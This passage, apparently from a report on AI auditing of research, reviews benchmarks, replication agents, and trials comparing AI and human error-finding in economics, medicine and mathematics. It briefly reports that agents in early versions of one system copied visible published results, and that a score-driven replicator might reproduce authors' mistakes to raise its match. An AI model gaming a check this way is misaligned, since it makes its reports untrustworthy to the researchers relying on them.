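A harder test uses discrepancies that people had found in real research. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected these for *SciCoQA* from reports on the code-sharing site GitHub and from published attempts to reproduce papers, mostly in AI. They gave 22 language models the papers and code and asked them to list discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the 92 real cases. The models had particular trouble when the paper left out something important that the code did, and when the files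 were long. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026), scores on planted errors were as high as 99%, though with a newer model and a different task.

Agents also report discrepancies that aren't there. A paper may describe in one sentence what takes fifty lines of code, and an agent can mistake ordinary details in those lines for departures from the text. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies this difference in detail as a source of false reports. Their system has several agents negotiate over what counts as a discrepancy, which improved recall and precision by up to 22.8%.

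Baumgärtner and Gurevych excluded plain bugs from their test because they considered them unrelated to how the paper describes the method. Their 46.7% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the same models would notice a bug such as a faulty join. Comparing the paper with the code also misses mistakes that appear in both, such as treating a column of inches as millimetres.

### Rewriting the analysis from the paper

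An agent can write its own code instead of reading the authors' code, and see whether it gets the same results. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that takes in a paper, its dataset and the codebook. GPT-5.2 writes code from the description in the paper, runs it, compares the output with the published table and scores the match out of 100. If the score is below 95, it lists the differences and tries again, up to 100 times. The system returns its best attempt and a list of the remaining differences.

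Kubota and colleagues had an AI agent replicate a 1996 sociology paper on which kinds of music people dislike. The agent's best score for the first table was 74, on attempt 18, and the next 82 attempts did not improve on it. In the first model, the education coefficient came out at −0.332 instead of −0.322, from 758 respondents instead of 787. An early attempt mistakenly treated Hispanic origin as missing for 93% of respondents, which cut one sample from 756 people to 37. Two research assistants who replicated the same paper by hand took about 45 hours and did about as well overall.

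The problem with this design is that the system has access to the answer it is supposed to get. With 100 attempts, it may reach the published number by a method the authors never used, or reproduce the authors' mistake because doing so raises the score. Kubota and colleagues acknowledge that trial and error can produce a match, and that a match does not prove the original claim. They had also tested the prototype on only one dataset, so its handling of merges is untested.

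*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent redoes a paper's analysis without seeing its results. In early versions, agents that could see the results often copied them. In the final version, one language model extracts a description of the methods from the paper, and another turns the published tables into blank templates. The agent that does the analysis receives only the description, the templates and the data, not the paper or its original code. It writes a Python script for each table, and a program compares the completed table with the original, cell by cell. Another agent then examines both sets of code to find the cause of each serious mismatch.

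The test covered 48 economics and political science papers that human teams had already reproduced. The best combination of model and software was GPT-5.4 with OpenCode, a program that lets a model use tools. In April 2026, 91% of its coefficients had the same sign as the originals, and over 80% were within the original 95% confidence interval. The weakest combination got 78% of the signs right, compared with the 68% it would get by guessing that every coefficient is positive. These figures exclude the coefficients that the agents failed to produce, almost a fifth of the total on average.

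The largest group of mismatches came from papers that described their methods incompletely or incorrectly. In one case, an agent had to guess which number stood for the Democrats in a column of party codes, and it guessed 100 instead of 200. Some of the largest differences arose because the data were in cents and the authors had reported dollars. This was harmless, but a real unit error could also make a coefficient 100 times too large or too small, so the auditor would have to establish the correct unit to tell the two apart.

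Agents can also get different results when they repeat an analysis. When Kohler and colleagues reran the analysis for 20 papers, most tables received similar grades each time, but about half the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs.

*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom. Each agent received a claim, the paper and a dataset, and chose its own analysis to test the claim. The main model, Claude Opus 4.7, produced a usable result for 169 of 180 studies. The table shows how often three models reached the same conclusion as the original authors, and how often they came close to the same effect size, measured in standard deviations.

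| Model (June 2026) | Same conclusion | Effect within 0.05 | Effect within 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 24% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 34% | 58% |
| GLM-5.1 | 83% | 31% | 55% |

Human analysts also get different results from the original authors. In the 82 studies where Holtdirk and colleagues could compare human analysts with Claude, the humans came within 0.05 of the published effect in 28% of cases and Claude did in 40%. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an error. If about a quarter of studies contain coding errors, as Brodeur and colleagues found in their sample, most of these mismatches must have other causes, such as reasonable differences in method or, for some studies, the use of data from a later replication.

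Rewriting a paper's code can in principle expose errors in the original. An agent that worked out Detroit's solar time from scratch would probably have divided by 15 and got a different answer from the clock study. Kohler and colleagues did not measure this, because they scored agents on agreement with the published results, so an agent lost marks if it was right and the paper was wrong. Rewriting the code also leaves every error in the data in place.

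### Looking up values elsewhere

When the data are wrong but the paper and code agree with them, an auditor may need outside information. It picks a quantity that someone else has also measured, finds the other figure, converts both to the same unit and period, and compares them. Hsiang's group did this with the World Bank's figures for Uzbekistan.

Researchers seem to have tested this less than the other procedures. The closest work uses agents to build datasets, which requires similar searching. In *Deep Research on a Loop* (Afonso, Galiani and colleagues, 2026), agents updated a database of tax breaks for eight Latin American and Caribbean countries. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Using agents to build economic datasets* (2026), the agents collected 129 sources and 136 records of evidence. They filled in all 22 descriptive fields but left gaps in the six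 types of numerical estimate, which are mostly what an auditor would need to find unit errors.

Many columns, such as the answers to a new survey, have no outside source to check them against. Two sources may also agree because one copied the other. Checking the mislabelled sea temperatures from Site 882 against another paper that used the same table would not have revealed the error.

Metacheck's containers block internet access for safety, and Alizadeh's and Kohler's groups both restricted web access to stop agents from finding the answers. An auditor under such restrictions can't consult World Bank data, so it needs a separate stage for looking things up.

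### Errors in the auditor's own code

The agent's queries and rewritten analyses are also code and can be wrong. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) gave six models 40 tasks in Stata, R and Python. The models got 84% of the results right when they only wrote a script, and 97% when they could also run it, revise it and decide when to stop. Another version of the abstract, which covers only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, reports a rise from 79% to 97%.

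Running the code removed almost all the loud failures, in which a script crashes or leaves out a result, but only about half of the silent ones, in which the script runs but returns a wrong value. In the six-model figures, failures fell from 16 per hundred to 3. If nearly all of those 3 were silent, about 6 of the original 16 were silent and 10 were loud. An agent can respond to an error message, but it has no sign that a number is wrong unless it knows roughly what the number should be.

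### A timezone error, step by step

Suppose a study uses a table of all the entries to Chicago's city trains in 2025, with one row per entry. The times in the column `entry_time` are in UTC, but the codebook lists them as local time. The usual first checks find nothing wrong, since every hour lies between 0 and 23, no times are missing and no row appears twice.

The agent can expose the error by counting entries by hour, once for January and once for July:

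```sql
SELECT EXTRACT(MONTH FROM entry_time) AS month,
       EXTRACT(HOUR FROM entry_time) AS hour,
       COUNT(*) AS entries
FROM trips
WHERE EXTRACT(MONTH FROM entry_time) IN (1, 7)
GROUP BY 1, 2
ORDER BY 1, 2;
```

Here are some of the rows it might get back, with invented counts in thousands:

| Hour in the file | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 4 | 3 |
| 13:00 | 200 | 310 |
| 14:00 | 310 | 160 |
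| 22:00 | 240 | 340 |
| 23:00 | 340 | 220 |

To interpret this answer, the agent must know that commuters mostly travel at around 08:00 and 17:00. In the file, the peaks are at 14:00 and 23:00 in January and at 13:00 and 22:00 in July, so the times are six hours late in winter and five in summer. The agent must also know that this exactly matches Chicago's offset from UTC, which is six hours behind in winter and five in summer. If the file were in London time, the peaks would be six hours late in both months, because London also moves its clocks forward in summer. A count for the whole year would combine the two patterns and make the cause harder to identify.

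The agent still has to read the code before it reports an error. If a later line converts the column from UTC to Chicago time, only the codebook is wrong and the results are unaffected. If no line does, every entry after 18:00 Chicago time in January has the next day's date, which affects any daily analysis. The agent can also introduce an error that goes unnoticed when it corrects the file. If it subtracts six hours throughout, January will look right, but July's peaks will appear an hour early, at 07:00 and 16:00. The conversion has to account for daylight saving time.

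This query works because train passengers keep regular hours. For events without a daily rhythm, such as earthquakes, the hourly counts would be roughly flat on any clock. The agent could instead look at 9 March 2025, when Chicago's clocks jumped from 02:00 to 03:00. A column in local time can't contain an event between those two times. In a UTC column, that hour corresponds to 20:00 to 21:00 on Saturday in Chicago, so it may well contain events. Even one such row shows that the column isn't in Chicago's clock time, though it doesn't identify which clock the file uses. If events are rare, finding none is only weak evidence that the column is in local time. The test would not work in Phoenix, where the clocks don't change.

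## The case that AI auditors are ready to screen research

Very few published studies get the attention that Hsiang's group gave to the figures for Uzbekistan. Most would get no audit of their data and code without AI, so supporters of AI auditing compare it with no audit. They want to screen research by running an AI auditor over many studies to decide which ones a person should examine. An auditor can be useful for this even if a good human investigator would do better. Supporters also point out that in eighteen months language models have gone from missing most planted errors to missing very few, while the price of a check has fallen sharply.

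### More papers than people can check

The teams in Brodeur and colleagues' project spent an average of 13 working days on each study. At that pace, one person working 220 days a year would need about 260 years to check the 4,452 replication packages, from only five journals, that Schwartz and colleagues ran through their workflow.

Human checks are also uneven. In Brodeur and colleagues' study, the verdict on a paper seems to have depended partly on who checked it. When teams varied the original analyses, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction, but more experienced teams found lower rates.

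Meanwhile, AI is adding to the number of papers. From January to April 2026, Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) at the University of Zurich generated 1,000 papers on the effects of taxes, subsidies, laws and other policies. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, the agent Claude Code comes up with the ideas, fetches real data from public sources, writes and runs the R scripts, and drafts the text. Eleven models from seven providers rank the ideas, review the drafts and audit the code, so that no model evaluates only its own work. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, who work on the project, write that they did not know how good the papers were, because having skilled people review them all would have cost too much. At 13 days per paper, one person would need 59 years to review them.

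Fourie (2026), in *Messy Research, Certification and the Monetization of Science*, argues that AI is reducing the effort of producing a polished manuscript faster than the effort of judging whether its contribution is valuable. Polish then becomes a weaker sign of quality, more people submit papers, and the average quality of uncertified papers can fall. An editor with more submissions than reviewers can either reject the excess papers unread or check them with a faster but less accurate tool, such as AI. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) compares these choices and points out that readers cannot tell a paper the tool passed from one an expert approved. A journal could avoid this problem by labelling the two differently.

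The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a three-year, $10 million pilot in which AI agents would read papers, rebuild the software used in them, run the analyses and flag results that do not reproduce. If the pilot succeeds, IFP expects the system to spread across science without much more government money. However, rerunning the code does not expose most data errors, so the pilot would also need auditors that can recognize a wrong number even when the code reproduces it.

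### How the CRED benchmark works

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott built CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), a benchmark that measures how well AI auditors find errors in policy evaluation papers. It is based on a codebook that sorts the errors such papers might contain into types. Test papers contain planted errors of these types, and an auditor's score is the share it detects.

The codebook has version numbers because its authors expect to revise it. The results from September 2026 use version 0.92. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott believe it covers the most important errors but don't claim it covers every error that could be checked. A high score therefore means only that an auditor finds the kinds of errors in the codebook.

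They illustrate what a good auditor should check with an imaginary paper written by AI. It states that the data came from the U.S. Census Bureau, that the analysis was a two-way fixed effects regression, and that a policy had a positive effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. (This kind of regression gives each place and each year its own baseline, then compares how outcomes changed in places that adopted the policy with how they changed elsewhere.) Each of these claims is either true or false, and a reliable auditor should report every false one.

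Some of the claims are easier to check than others. The code shows which regression the agent ran. Arithmetic shows whether the effect, standard error and p-value are consistent. A p-value of 0.02 corresponds to a t-statistic of about 2.33, so an effect of 15 percentage points should have a standard error of about 15 / 2.33 = 6.4 percentage points. If the table gives 0.64, at least one of the reported numbers is wrong.

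But the same arithmetic can't catch a unit error that affects the whole outcome column, because the effect and its standard error change by the same factor, as in the rainfall example. To find such an error, an auditor has to open the data and work out what the column measures.

### Rising recall and falling prices

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report a rapid improvement since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

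| Models | Recall | Missed out of 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| First reasoning models, early 2025 | about 30% | about 70 |
| Best models, February 2026 | about 83% | about 17 |
| Codex 5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 99% | 1 |

They had tested 80 configurations by September, and the top score among that many is usually partly luck. Suppose ten models each catch 97% of errors on average, and each takes a separate test with 200 errors. The average model will miss six, but the best of the ten will typically miss only two or three and score about 99%. Luck like this can't explain a rise from 30%, but it could make a model that misses three errors in a hundred appear to miss only one.

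The 99% also covers all the planted errors, so it doesn't give the recall for data errors alone, but it does limit how low that recall could be. If a tenth of the planted errors were data errors, and every error that Codex 5.6 Sol missed was one of them, it would still have found 90% of the data errors. If only one planted error in fifty was a data error, it might have missed half of them. The best models of February missed 17 errors in a hundred, so they could have missed every data error in either case. The worst-case recall for data errors therefore improved more between February and July than the rise from 83% to 99% suggests.

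Prices have fallen faster than recall has risen. The lowest price for finding half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year, and the lowest price for finding 20% of them fell more than 400-fold in eight months. If checking a paper at 50% recall had cost $9 at the start of that year, it would have cost 10 cents at the end, and the cost of checking Project APE's 1,000 papers would have fallen from $9,000 to $100.

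These are the prices of weak audits, though, and a weak audit is a poor first filter. If a ten-cent check runs on every paper but flags only half of the faulty ones, and an expensive model reads only the flagged papers, the two together can find at most 50% of the faulty papers.

Combining cheap models works better than using one. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that ensembles, in which several models contribute to the same audit, can be highly cost-effective even when most of the models are ones anyone can download. If three models each find 60% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of errors. But models tend to have trouble with the same errors, so the actual gain is smaller. Their false alarms also add up unless a later step removes them.

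### Several errors, false alarms and confidence

The 99% comes from papers with a single planted error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall falls when a paper contains more than one error, as many real papers do. A scan of the 1,000 APE papers found errors in all of them and at least one severe error in 842, according to a passage from The Economist quoted by Cowen (2026) in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*.

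How much missed errors matter depends on what the audit is for. Suppose a paper has five errors and the auditor has an 80% chance of finding each, regardless of whether it finds the others. It will find all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so its list would be a bad guide for an author who wants to fix the paper. But it would be very good at picking out papers for a person to examine, because it would miss all five errors in only about one in 3,000 such papers (0.2⁵ = 0.0003). The real chance of missing everything is probably higher, since one confusing script can hide several errors. The person who examines the paper also has to keep looking after confirming the first error, because it may be the least important of the five.

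Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 18 configurations on papers with two errors and 10 on repeated audits. Neither test includes all the newest models yet, so the drop in recall may differ for the models people would use today.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also measured precision, which requires a separate test. The benchmark's designers know which error they planted, but anything else an auditor reports could be a false alarm or a real mistake that was already in the paper, so someone has to check it. An expert, Bente Presse, judged the auditor's findings. The auditor was Codex 5.5 on its high setting, which had the best recall when the researchers chose it. Codex 5.6 Sol later overtook it, so the headline recall and the precision come from different models. Codex 5.6 Sol's 99% recall is consistent with it being better on both measures, but also with it finding more errors partly because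 it flags more things.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's last reservation is that an AI auditor's confidence scores, which state how sure it is of each finding, are too poorly calibrated to determine when human review is unnecessary. If the scores were well calibrated, about 95% of the findings marked "95% sure" would be real, for example. An editor could then accept 200 such findings without a human check and expect about 10 to be false. If only 70% were real, the editor would unknowingly accept about 60 false ones.

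They conclude that automated verification of policy research "may soon be feasible at scale, reliably and cheaply". This is more cautious than the view that auditors are ready now, but the two are compatible if a person checks what the auditor flags. Their results provide much stronger support for using AI to choose which papers people read first than for letting it approve papers on its own.

### AI against human reviewers in medicine

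A study from October 2026 compares AI with human reviewers. Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and his colleagues built on a 2008 experiment in which 607 reviewers read three clinical research papers without knowing that the papers contained deliberate errors. According to Geekweek Interia's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?*, the reviewers found about 27% of the errors. The 15 language models in the new study found between 53% and 96%, and Claude Opus 5.5 did best. The models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per manuscript.

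The old papers and their errors had been public for years, so the models might have learned the answers in training. Rust's group therefore added a second set of manuscripts, randomized trials published in 2026 that contained the same 14 types of error, according to *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), a report in the Russian science magazine N + 1. Opus 5.5 did slightly better on the newer papers, scoring up to 99%. It should have done worse if it had been relying on memory, so this is good evidence that the model can recognize such errors in papers it has not seen before.

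Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews against a fixed answer key without being told who had written them. The judges and the winning model all come from Anthropic, and models may be lenient towards reviews written in a style like their own. The fixed key reduces this risk, since the judges only had to decide whether a review mentioned a particular error. But the score doesn't fall when a review adds baseless complaints, so it measures recall, not precision.

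The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the human reviewers. They didn't know there were errors to find, and referees normally have to judge a paper's importance and clarity as well. People looking specifically for errors would probably have scored above 27%. But ordinary refereeing is the right baseline for screening, because it is the only check most papers get.

None of this is direct evidence about data errors, because the errors were methodological, such as faulty random assignment of patients to groups, and a reader can find them in the manuscript without opening any data. Гоменюк also warns that a mistake in an article does not prove a fundamental flaw in the study behind it, and recommends treating the models more like a spell checker than a replacement for reviewers.

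Mathematicians have had similar success on a small scale. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, which contained a subtle calculation that the author had wondered about for some time. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol traced the problem to the proof of Theorem 17. Five out of five is encouraging but doesn't establish high precision, since an auditor whose flags are right only 55% of the time would get five in a row about once in twenty attempts. Proofs are also easier to audit than datasets in one respect, because a proof's argument is on the page, while the meaning of a dataset's columns often isn't written down.

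Auditors of empirical work therefore need to open the files, and some evidence suggests that doing so makes them more dependable. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing each other's work. Maier concludes that the agents are reliable checkers when they run the code. The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all.

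Such a ledger would quickly expose a number that an author had typed in by hand, but a number in the wrong unit can still be correctly linked to its output file. The 32 corrections are a good sign, but we can't calculate recall from them without knowing how many errors remained. The setting was also favourable. Most of the experiments trained or tested small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code. They couldn't do that if the doubt was about how someone recorded weights at a clinic ten years ago.

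### Thousands of replication packages

Schwartz and colleagues used AI to check real data and code on a large scale. They downloaded every available replication package for articles published since 2000 in the five top-ranked general economics journals, which include *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*. A language model then reran the original calculations and compared the results with the published ones. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the 4,452 cases, or 78%.

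A discrepancy here is a difference between the published result and the rerun's result. It can come from an error in the study, such as a table that the authors forgot to update after changing their code, but also from a newer version of the software or a mistake by the language model. Schwartz and colleagues use reproduction partly to check the workflow's interpretation of the original code, so some discrepancies may come from misinterpretation. A data error such as a rainfall column in inches produces no discrepancy, because the rerun uses the same data.

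The 78% also sounds worse than it is, because a single mismatch anywhere in an article or its appendix counts as a discrepancy for the whole article. Suppose an article contains 300 numbers and each has a 0.5% chance of not matching. The chance that all 300 match is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%, so 78% of such articles would have at least one discrepancy even though 99.5% of their numbers are right. Brodeur and colleagues' reproducibility rate of more than 85% is for published claims, not whole articles with their appendices, which helps explain why it is so much higher than 22% in a sample from similar journals. The 78% may still change, since Schwartz and colleagues are improving their workflow as they learn from individual cases and have more to compute for the appendices.

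The researchers state that the workflow is not meant to evaluate articles, although they had a language model assess how stable the conclusions were in a sample of them. Citing their project as having found errors in 3,460 articles would be wrong. Schwartz worked on it as a contractor for Anthropic, which sells language models, but according to the paper, the company does not endorse the results.

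The workflow's attempts to improve the code are better evidence of its abilities. In 496 articles, it made a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or greater accuracy, by rewriting the same calculation more efficiently, replacing an approximation with an exact formula, or using a better algorithm. Replacing an algorithm and still getting the right answer is hard without understanding what the code computes. An auditor needs the same understanding to notice that code computes the wrong thing, although making code faster doesn't require knowing facts about the data, such as whether a measurement is in inches.

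The workflow also automates the kind of test that led Hsiang's group to Uzbekistan. For 1,908 articles, it tested whether removing a single unit would greatly change a result. In about half of them (963), removing one unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. Earlier researchers had demonstrated a similar check on nine published articles. Running the check on almost two thousand gives human investigators a list of places to look, which nobody had for the climate study until Hsiang's group made one.

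Most entries on such a list are probably harmless. Articles report many estimates, and some are close to zero, where a change of more than 100% means little. If an estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.05 becomes −0.01, it has changed by 150%, but it was indistinguishable from zero before and still is. A useful screen would rank the 963 articles, starting with those in which a main conclusion depends on one unit. It would then compare that unit's values with an outside source.

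In another project, described by Schwartz and colleagues, Muravyev (2026) used a language model to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 finance articles from the underlying databases instead of the replication packages. Rerunning the authors' prepared files repeats any faulty join made before they were saved, but rebuilding the data from the original databases means doing the join again. If the authors lost seven states, the new version may have all fifty, and the two results can differ. This approach suits finance because many researchers use the same commercial databases, but if a study uses its authors' own survey, there is no other source from which to rebuild the data.

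## The case that people must still find the errors

An auditor has to suspect an error before checking for it, and the check itself is often quick. In the Chicago train example, a single query exposed the timezone error, but the agent first had to think of comparing the hourly counts in January and July. People who doubt AI auditors argue that knowing what to suspect is harder than running the check and requires knowledge of the subject. They think an agent can be excellent at running checks and still miss an error because it runs the wrong ones.

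An auditor that doesn't know which comparisons matter can't solve the problem by checking everything, because it will raise too many false alarms. A table with 50 columns has 1,225 pairs of columns (50 × 49 / 2). If the auditor tests every pair and flags any pattern that would appear by chance one time in twenty, it will raise about 61 alarms even when nothing is wrong. Someone who knows the field would start with the few comparisons that matter.

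Some questions can't be settled from the files. The magazine City Journal describes a study in which 150 AI agents analyzed data from the New York Stock Exchange. The agents reached different conclusions about whether trading volume had gone up or down, depending on whether they measured it in dollars or in shares. Both measures are legitimate, so an auditor has to know which one the research question calls for.

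Having knowledge doesn't guarantee using it at the right moment, as Martín-Olalla and Mira's first reading of the clock study's code showed. The same may be true of language models, even though they were trained on more text about crops, clocks and currencies than any economist has read.

### A randomized trial with 103 teams

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, PNAS, 2026) is the most direct comparison of people and AI. Between February and November 2024, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues held seven events where 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, checked published studies in economics, political science and psychology. They randomly sorted the researchers into 103 teams, mostly of three, and then randomly assigned each team to one of three groups. The 33 human-only teams could not use AI. The 35 AI-assisted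 teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. The 35 AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and were trusted not to look at the article, code or data themselves.

Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors, and propose two robustness checks, extra analyses that test whether a result holds up. The events used twelve studies in total, and every event included two with coding errors that the lead authors had found earlier and not made public. The errors included faulty merges, wrongly defined variables, and differences between the code and the article. An error counted as major if it could in theory affect the claims being tested.

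| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams and about seven times as many as AI-led teams. The gap with AI-assisted teams is less certain because the raw difference is barely significant (p = 0.049), although it becomes clearer after adjusting for team size, event, software and skill (p = 0.006). Human-only teams using Stata found more major errors than every other group, so the advantage may be smaller for people who work in R.

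AI-led teams did badly mainly because they missed errors. Brodeur and colleagues found no evidence that these teams raised more false alarms than human-only teams, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of about one false alarm per team. Even with equal numbers of false alarms, a smaller share of the AI-led teams' reports would be correct, because they found so few real errors. If both groups had averaged 0.68 false alarms per team, the average for the whole trial, about 80% of the human-only teams' reports would have been correct, compared with 57% of the AI-led teams' reports.

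The average team missed 85% of the errors that the organizers already knew about. Judging by the differences between the groups, human-only teams found roughly 22% of these errors, AI-assisted teams 18% and AI-led teams 7%. People did better than the AI of 2024, but they were far from dependable.

The trial also provides weaker evidence that people are needed to find unit, timezone and merge errors, which mostly arise while researchers prepare the data. In an exploratory analysis of data-preparation errors, AI-assisted teams found almost exactly as many as human-only teams. AI-led teams found about 0.4 fewer per team, a difference that could be due to chance. AI-led teams found clearly fewer regression errors than human-only teams, and clearly fewer transcription errors, such as an article that gives −0.034 when the code produces 0.034.

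### Old models in a chat window

The obvious reply is that the trial tested AI that is now out of date. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through ChatGPT, uploading files and often copying code back and forth by hand. In focus groups the following spring, participants complained that ChatGPT made things up, could process only part of long inputs, and led them into long rounds of debugging. They already knew the trial's main results, which may have affected their memories, but these are well-known problems with the models of that time.

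The trial's 37% is a poor guide to what agents can do, because they now run the code themselves, and the best one in Alizadeh and colleagues' test completed 93% of its reproduction tasks. Recall on the CRED benchmark also rose from about 30% to 99% after the trial ended. Brodeur and colleagues themselves describe the AI-led result as probably a lower bound on what AI can do.

The AI-assisted result is harder to dismiss because these teams had everything the human-only teams had, plus ChatGPT, and still found fewer major errors. A better model might not fix this if people check less carefully when they have an assistant. However, the AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT more found more errors than those that used it less, which is the opposite of what we would expect if relying on it caused the problem. That difference was not statistically significant, so the cause remains unclear.

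### Ten problems in a study of inventors

The economist Michael Wiebe tested newer models on a paper whose errors he had spent years working out. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) used data on 109,846 inventors and found that they produce more and better patents after moving to a city with many others in their field. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, relied on the paper in its work on housing policy and hired Wiebe to extend it.

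Wiebe instead found ten problems, described in *Moretti replication published in AER*. Two of them undermine the claim that larger clusters cause more patenting. Moretti's analysis of inventors who moved used a model that did not measure the effect of moving. He also used an instrumental variable, a substitute for cluster size that should not be affected by local causes such as subsidies. The code for this variable was meant to calculate changes over time, but it did not sort the data by city, so it subtracted one city's figure from another's. When Wiebe corrected these problems, neither analysis showed an effect.

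Another mistake put values in the wrong year. Moretti wanted to know whether inventors who were already on the rise tended to move to larger clusters, so he related each year's patents to cluster size in the five years before and after. Statisticians call the earlier values lags and the later ones leads. The code found them by row number, taking the row above as the previous year and the row below as the next. But inventors have no row for a year in which they file no patents. Suppose an inventor files patents in 2001, 2002 and 2005:

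| Year | Cluster size | Previous year's size, according to the code | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 40 | none | none |
| 2002 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 2005 | 90 | 50 | none |

The code treats the 2002 figure as if it came from 2004. The entry should be blank because the data have no row for 2004. When Wiebe fixed the code, the sample shrank and the estimate was no longer statistically significant. In a version limited to pharmaceutical patents, only 58 observations remained and the regression failed altogether. An auditor could find the mistake by checking whether successive rows are always one year apart, but nothing in the output shows that this check is needed.

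For his test, described in *Can AI do replications?*, Wiebe gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the paper, its README and the relevant code for each problem. He asked whether the method was sound and whether the code carried it out correctly. He also tried Refine, a service that reviews whole papers and isn't designed to evaluate code. He graded the answers out of ten:

| Problem | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Refine |
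|---|---|---|---|
| Leads and lags taken from the wrong years | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong model for inventors who move | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Instrumental variable not sorted by city | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Citations per patent miscalculated | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Terms missing from a comparison of cluster sizes | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Gaps between patents filled incorrectly | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Effect of changing the time unit misunderstood | 3 | 3 | 0 |
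| Wrong cluster size in a comparison of quality | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Team size adjusted for twice | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Many-to-many merges | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 5.8 | 5.9 | 2.3 |

GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2 and Refine all caught the sorting error, one of the two most serious problems. GPT-5.4 also caught the use of row numbers for leads and lags. GPT-5.2 noticed that some years were missing but wrongly assumed that another part of the code had filled them in. Refine did not mention the problem.

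Both GPT models detected the many-to-many merges from the code alone. Wiebe had discovered them because the same regression kept giving him different results. He explains why in the appendix to his published comment, *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors: Comment*. Several firms can own one patent, and Stata puts tied rows in a random order, so each run could match an inventor with a different firm. The published article contained a clue, since it gives the main estimate as 0.0676, 0.0669 and 0.0662 in different places.

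The models did worse when they had to follow a quantity from one file to another. Moretti divided both patents and citations among coauthors. If two inventors share a patent with 10 citations, each gets half a patent and 5 citations. The code calculated citations per patent as 5 / 0.5 = 10, which cancels the adjustment. According to Wiebe, it should have divided by the whole patent, giving 5 / 1 = 5. This resembles a unit error, because the result should be each coauthor's share but isn't. Both GPT models missed it. The definitions are in a separate cleaning file, and each division looks reasonable by itself.

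The same analysis contains a mistake that GPT-5.2 caught and the newer GPT-5.4 missed. Zero has no logarithm, so the code added 0.00001 to the citation counts before taking logs. On the log scale, going from zero citations to one is then a step of about 11.5, while going from one to two is a step of 0.7. The result therefore depends mostly on whether a patent has any citations. When Wiebe raised the constant to 1, the estimated effect of cluster size fell from 0.117 to −0.023. After correcting both mistakes, he found that patents from larger clusters receive fewer citations, not more.

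The models also missed errors in the reasoning behind the analyses. Neither GPT model recognized that the analysis of moves used the wrong kind of statistical model, although both found faults in its code. They also didn't catch that Moretti adjusted for team size after already dividing patents among team members. These misses support the view that subject knowledge is the hard part, since code can do exactly what its author intended and still be wrong for the research question.

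Wiebe made the test easier in some ways. He directed the GPT models to each faulty result and gave them the relevant files, so they had much less to search. He also told them in the prompt to watch for code that works only when no years are missing, a strong hint about the leads and lags. Some of his criticism may also have been in their training data. The blog post *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* (2026) mentions that the same blog had discussed his replication a couple of years earlier.

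In other ways the test probably understates what an AI auditor could do. The GPT models read the code but did not run it, and an agent that ran it twice could have seen the results change. Their answers also varied between attempts, and GPT-5.2 overlooked the missing terms in this one after catching them in earlier ones. Taking the better GPT score for each problem raises the average to 7.2, so using both models would have helped. But using both would also combine their false alarms, which Wiebe did not test for.

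Wiebe concludes that the models are useful as a first pass or an independent check. A screening tool only has to identify papers that need a specialist's review, and catching the sorting error would have been enough for that. But an author who fixed only what GPT-5.4 reported would have kept the wrong model for moves and the wrong sign on citations.

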